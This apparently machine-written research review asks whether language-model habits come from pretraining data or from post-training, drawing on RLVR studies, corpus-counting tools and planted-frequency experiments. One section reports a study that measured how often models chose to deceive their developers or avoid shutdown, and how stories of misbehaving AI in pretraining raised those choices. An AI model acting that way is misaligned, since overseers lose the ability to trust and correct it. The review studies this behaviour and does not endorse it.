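Training can lower pass@k while raising average accuracy. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

A fall in pass@k can also hide new successes. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail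 all 256 about 8% of the time.

Fine-tuning can add abilities the base model lacks when it uses solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on such solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated reinforcement learning with SFT on small sets of solutions from a teacher model. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5.

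### A barrier in theory

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved that the base model can create a barrier to reinforcement learning. In their theory, each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the model gets a reward only if every token is right. If the base model gives that response probability p, the number of reward checks training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. For a model that picks at random from 10 tokens at each of 20 positions, p is 10⁻²⁰, so training would in practice never find the response. If the reward instead checks the response after each token, the number grows with the number of positions times the number of possible tokens, which is 20 × 10 = 200 in this example.

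These results rest on the strong assumptions that only the model's last layer learns and that the features it works with separate right tokens from wrong ones by a clear margin. The proof that no method can do much better concerns the worst case. Real maths problems usually have many acceptable solutions, so the barrier could be much lower in practice.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested similar ideas by changing the starting model. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and fine-tuned it further to make the correct answer to one contest problem more or less likely. Then they applied reinforcement learning to each version. The table shows how often each version solved the problem.

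| Reinforcement learning | Answer made more likely | Unmodified | Answer suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Reward for intermediate steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. Their table supports a weaker claim, because the unmodified model already solved the problem 3.9% of the time, and the version that started at 0% stayed there. The detailed reward also gave credit for five parts of a known solution, so it gave the model information about how to solve the problem.

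Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards show how much the prompts matter. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, yet training on 100 maths prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths scores. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores barely improved on one test and fell on another. When the SFT version of Olmo 3 trained on 100 maths prompts, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that a model's most common answers collect the most random rewards, so narrow training reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. The narrow set of prompts was also much smaller, so repetition may matter as well as variety.

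### Evidence for new abilities

The best recent evidence that longer training adds abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on an artificial system for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what its corpus contained, which was only single rewriting steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, going one step at a time exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps.

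The pretrained model failed all 32 of the hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, so a short training run would have missed most of the change.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. That version rarely solved problems too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. Because the token limit made these problems hard, the new ability is a faster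 way of doing something the model could probably do slowly.

Pretraining still affected what reinforcement learning could add. The small model developed shortcuts readily if its corpus often showed several simplifying steps in a row. It developed far fewer when the corpus had a similar proportion of simplifying steps but fewer in a row.

These findings conflict less with Yue and colleagues' than they first seem to. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so even a change from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.9 counts as reweighting in the formula for the optimum π*. In practice, though, training has to find a response before it can make it likely. Suppose a solution needs three independent shortcuts, each with a probability of 1%. The model will produce all three about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems first raises each probability to 50%, it will produce all three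 about once in eight attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on a mixture of easier and harder problems, which may have helped in this way.

### When both stages are necessary

In another experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which Qwen2-1.5B produced it from 0.31% to only 0.71%. When they used fine-tuning to raise the rate to 7.96% beforehand, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. Reinforcement learning alone added 0.4 percentage points, fine-tuning alone added about 7.7, and the two together added 92.2. About 84 of those 92.2 points required both, so they can't sensibly be assigned to either alone.

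If post-training works by amplifying tendencies that are slight in the base model, then both stages are needed to make such a tendency dominant. Which stage explains the result depends on what is being compared. Comparing a base model with its chat version shows what post-training changed, while giving two different base models the same post-training shows how much the starting point mattered.

For refusals, Kissane and colleagues made only the first comparison, and found that post-training raised the average rate from 48% to 90%. This 42-point increase doesn't show how often the chat versions would have refused if their base models never had. They might still have refused 90% of requests, since post-training can teach refusals directly.

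Some habits don't look like amplification at all, such as the favourite numbers in Ansari's tests, which usually changed after post-training.

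## What experiment would separate the two sources?

Juzek and Ward found that post-training made "underscore" far more common in Llama's writing, but how much of the word's excess over human writing arose earlier is unknown, partly because nobody outside Meta can count the word in Llama's corpus. To divide up a habit like this, researchers need its frequency at five points, from human writing to the text that users see. The total excess is then a product of four ratios:

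emitted / human = (corpus / human) × (base / corpus) × (post-trained / base) × (emitted / post-trained).

They can be called the selection, learning, post-training and decoding ratios. The figures below are invented.

| Text | Uses per million words | Ratio to the row above | Share of the excess, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 10 | – | – |
| Corpus | 15 | 1.5 (selection) | 16% |
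| Base model | 18 | 1.2 (learning) | 7% |
| Post-trained model | 90 | 5 (post-training) | 65% |
| Emitted text | 120 | 1.33 (decoding) | 12% |

The chatbot uses the word 12 times as often as people do. The four percentage increases (50%, 20%, 400% and 33%) add up to 503%, but the total increase is 1,100%, so they can't serve as shares of it. The extra uses per million do add up, but the size of each step depends on the steps before it. Decoding adds 30 uses here, and would have added only 6 if post-training had left the word at 18. Logarithms avoid both problems, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

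log 12 = log 1.5 + log 1.2 + log 5 + log 1.33.

Decoding contributes log 1.33 regardless of the starting frequency. This assumes that the decoder would also multiply the base model's frequency by 1.33. Researchers can check this by applying the same decoding settings to the base model. If the factor differs, fine-tuning and decoding interact, and neither accounts for a fixed share of the change.

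The share of lost variety attributed to greedy decoding also depends on the measure. Wu and Farnia report three measures of variety for OLMo 1B, each applied to the corpus, plain samples and greedy outputs. On a log scale, greedy decoding accounts for 70% of the total loss by their main effective count, 55% by a version that gives more weight to common kinds of text, and 75% by the share of distinct two-word sequences.

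### Measuring the ratios

Only a few developers release enough to measure all four. Heineman (2026), in slides about the Allen Institute for AI's models, lists weights, intermediate checkpoints, recipes and all the data among the things a fully open model comes with. InfoQ (2025) reports that the Olmo 3 release includes both the 9.3-trillion-token Dolma 3 corpus and the post-training data.

Search tools make it practical to count phrases in text of this size. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the engine can count them by finding the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists 13 indexes, including the Pile, several versions of Dolma and the training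 data of three post-trained OLMo models. The largest have 4.6 trillion tokens. There is no index for Olmo 3.

The index for a post-trained OLMo 2 model has about 35 billion more tokens than the one for the main pretraining mix, presumably from midtraining and post-training. Anyone measuring the learning ratio should therefore count midtraining text but leave out the post-training examples, which the base model never saw.

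A related tool, infini-gram mini, covers seven crawls of the web from January to July 2025, as well as the Pile and a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline. Its index uses raw bytes instead of tokens, so a search can begin or end in the middle of a word (*Infini-gram mini*, 2025). In the sample searches on its *API Endpoint* page, "University of Washington" occurs 893,632 times in the January crawl (98 times per billion bytes) and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline (192 times per billion bytes). Filtering may have roughly doubled the frequency of the name, although DCLM-baseline comes from older crawls and the web may have changed since then.

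OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's output and finding passages that appear word for word in its training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It is less useful for habits that don't depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. A match also doesn't prove influence, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. Influence functions are meant to estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer, and Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to look for the origins of a model's social reasoning.

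For the other ratios, researchers have to generate text. They should start with plain sampling, at temperature 1 and without top-k or top-p, before trying the settings that a chatbot uses. If the developer has released a checkpoint from each stage, they can split the post-training ratio further into ratios for SFT, DPO and RLVR.

Measuring how often a model uses rare words requires a lot of text. A word used 18 times per million words would appear 100 times in about 5.6 million words, and chance alone would make that count uncertain by about 10%. A count of 100 isn't quite enough to distinguish a learning ratio of 1.2 from no change. The uncertainty is greater if the uses cluster in a few texts, as those of "Deborah" did in one base model's output.

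### Prompts that suit both models

A request in chat format is an unusual document for a base model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this undermines many comparisons of base and post-trained models, a problem they call the instruction-following confound. A base model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be continuing the text in another plausible way, since textbooks, for example, sometimes give a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake.

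Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 in which the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner." The obvious completion is "Sam made dinner" for the first kind of prompt, which is valid, and "Ann had lunch" for the second, which is invalid. Most of the models usually gave the obvious completion to both kinds. The researchers conclude that the valid answers aren't evidence of logical reasoning and that the invalid ones aren't evidence of a reasoning bias.

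They recommend that research on reasoning concentrate on post-trained models. Base models can still be good subjects for research on corpus statistics, because pretraining rewards plausible continuation, but the prompt has to resemble text in the corpus. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the base model and the post-trained model continue the same passages of human writing, with no instructions.

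That solution creates a problem for the post-trained model, whose users mostly send it chat messages. It is therefore better to test both models with both kinds of prompt. In another invented example, these are a word's uses per million words:

| Prompt | Base model | Post-trained model | Post-training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of an article | 18 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Chat request for an article | 45 | 90 | 2 |

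When both models get the same prompt, the increase from post-training is at most twofold. Someone who gave each model only its usual kind of prompt would compare 18 with 90 and wrongly attribute the whole fivefold increase to post-training.

Changing the prompt in smaller steps can show which part of it matters. *The Price of Format* (2025) compares the variety of a model's answers under several formats, including the full chat template, a fake one with the same layout but meaningless markers, and a plain dialogue with the labels "User" and "Assistant". If the real template reduced variety and the fake one didn't, the markers would be responsible.

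Chan and colleagues also warn that a base model given worked examples may copy their superficial features, such as how often each answer appears. This is a particular problem in tests of random choice, which measure how often the model gives each answer. Drawing new examples at random for every prompt and averaging the results would reduce the problem.

### Counting the right text

The corpus counts should also come from a context comparable to the prompt. *The One-Word Census* asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, and on average the most common answer made up 63% of the answers in its category. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to each word's general frequency, that figure would have been 12%. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, yet 92% of the answers for vegetables were "carrot" and 4 out of 828 were "potato".

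This is good evidence that the models don't simply repeat common words. It doesn't show that they depart from their corpora, because "potato" may be common in recipes and still be a rare answer to a request for a vegetable. A better baseline would be the words that follow phrases such as "name a vegetable" in the corpus. Infini-gram can list the tokens that follow a phrase and estimate their frequencies from a sample of at most 1,000 occurrences. Longer phrases match the prompt more closely but may not occur at all. For words that models overuse in essays, the baseline would be their frequency in the corpus's essays.

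Another difficulty is that developers don't use every document equally. For Olmo 3, Ai2 (the Allen Institute) publishes the pool of midtraining data it considered separately from the mix it used. Suppose a word occurs 10 times per million in 90% of a collection and 60 times per million in the other 10%, which the developer repeats seven times. A count of the collection gives 15 uses per million, but the text that the model trains on has

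(0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 60) / (0.9 + 0.7) = 31.9.

A base model that matched its training text perfectly would then seem to have a learning ratio of 2.1 instead of 1. Weighting each document by the number of times it appeared in training corrects this error.

Even these weights are approximate, because the order of the documents matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts at different phases of pretraining in six models with a billion parameters each. The models could forget texts that appeared only early in pretraining.

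### Planting a known frequency

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing the frequency themselves. Hubble shows how to do this in realistic corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues assigned each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times, and removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general performance. Wei and colleagues were studying memorisation, and found that it depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. The same method could test whether models reproduce the proportions of their training text.

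Researchers could add to a training corpus thousands of differently worded stories about an invented town where hosts offer their guests tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. They would train a base model on this corpus, then give it the openings of new stories and measure the probability it assigns to each drink. Because the rest of the corpus may favour tea, they would also train a second model with the drinks swapped in the planted stories.

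Each base model would then go through three kinds of further training with the same number of updates:

- **Control:** ordinary pretraining text that doesn't mention the town.
- **Neutral post-training:** examples and rewards that favour neither drink.
- **Biased post-training:** examples or rewards that favour coffee.

The control is necessary because any further training might make the model forget the stories. Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder as a similar control for random choices. Here are the probabilities of tea that three explanations predict, where 80% represents any clear error in the base model.

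| Explanation | Base model | Control | Neutral post-training | Biased post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining causes the departures | 80% | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Post-training adds its own preferences | 70% | about 70% | about 70% | well below 70% |
| Post-training sharpens existing preferences | 70% | about 70% | well above 70% | depends on the strength of the bias |

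If the strong form of the fine-tuning argument is right, the first two results must be 70%. The weak form allows a small error in those results, as long as post-training adds a much larger one. In the swapped version, sharpening should push the results towards coffee. Training another pair of models on a 50/50 split would test whether post-training enlarges small errors left by pretraining.

Several studies have carried out parts of this design, though none of those below includes every part.

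### Planted frequencies without post-training

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether base models match a 50/50 split between correct and incorrect solutions built into their training text. The corpus contained 5,000 maths problems, each once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov scored the models by dividing the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every error the corpus-writing program could have made. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

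A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When they all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions were equally long. The base model therefore departed from its training frequencies when the errors were random and came close to matching them when the errors were consistent, with no post-training in either case.

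The more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single error, would have exaggerated the departure. Suppose a model matches the frequencies in its training text by giving the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten possible errors 5%. The correct solution is still ten times as likely as any single error. When the correct solution was compared with a single error, Krestnikov's model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time.

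Some of the 9-point excess could still come from how it was measured. If the model put some of its probability on malformed errors that the program would never write, the correct solution's share would rise, because the total leaves those strings out. LeBrun and colleagues found this kind of misplaced probability in their own small models. Model size also matters. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, scored only 18.6% against random errors. In a related experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scores ranged from about 5 points above 50% to 7 points below, depending on whether the model could learn which error to expect. These departures are clear but small compared with how much post-training changed the numbers chatbots pick most often.

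### Known corpora followed by reinforcement learning

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of maths text, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The mixtures included sets of solved problems in recognisable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM are written in one style of Python code, those in OpenMathInstruct1 in another, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 in ordinary language.

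One model with 150 million parameters was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its solutions followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% followed TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning soon made nearly all of them follow TinyGSM, the less common format. Using eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four barely changed the base model's split, but reinforcement learning then shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start.

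A comparison of base and post-trained models can therefore miss something that pretraining contributed. But the experiment doesn't measure how well the base models matched their corpus. The base model used OpenMathInstruct1's format more often than TinyGSM's, even though four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 have about 7.2 million solutions and TinyGSM has 12.3 million. The model may have learned the proportions incorrectly, or the test questions may have been more like the problems in OpenMathInstruct1. Zhao and colleagues also evaluated their models with greedy decoding or at a temperature of 0.7, either of which can exaggerate a preference.

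The reward wasn't neutral either, because the formats differed in accuracy. A neutral version would need formats the base model could use equally well. The results also depended on other conditions. A larger KL penalty preserved some of the less favoured solutions, and a model with a billion parameters, trained on all three sets, came to favour ordinary language even though that had been its least common format.

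### Different pretraining, identical post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in the corpus and kept post-training the same. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in situations where it could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. To reduce the effect of the prompt, they averaged over eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the two answers in both orders). The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful answer.

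| Pretraining text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

All the models then went through the same post-training (SFT and DPO). With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The gap between these two was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training. The model with bad examples did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training didn't preserve the order of the base models.

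These results are strong evidence that pretraining can still influence a chatbot's behaviour after post-training. They can't show whether the base models matched their corpora, because the added documents don't determine the correct rate of harmful choices. The experiment also has no control with ordinary further pretraining.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two existing models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, instead of pretraining new ones. They fine-tuned each model three times on each of two instruction datasets, then measured 32 biases known from human psychology, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question. Models from the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well the models form separate groups, where 1 is the maximum,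 grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. The pattern is weak even when models are grouped by base, but it appeared again in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus, so the design can't isolate the effect of the corpora. The biases were also often almost absent before fine-tuning. On a test of whether an argument's believability affects judgements of its validity, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning made the biases visible, and the base model seems to have influenced their direction.

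Zhao and colleagues' experiment may be the easiest to extend into the full design, because their smaller models have only 150 million parameters. The extended experiment would need formats of equal difficulty, plain sampling at temperature 1, and a control group of models that continued ordinary pretraining.
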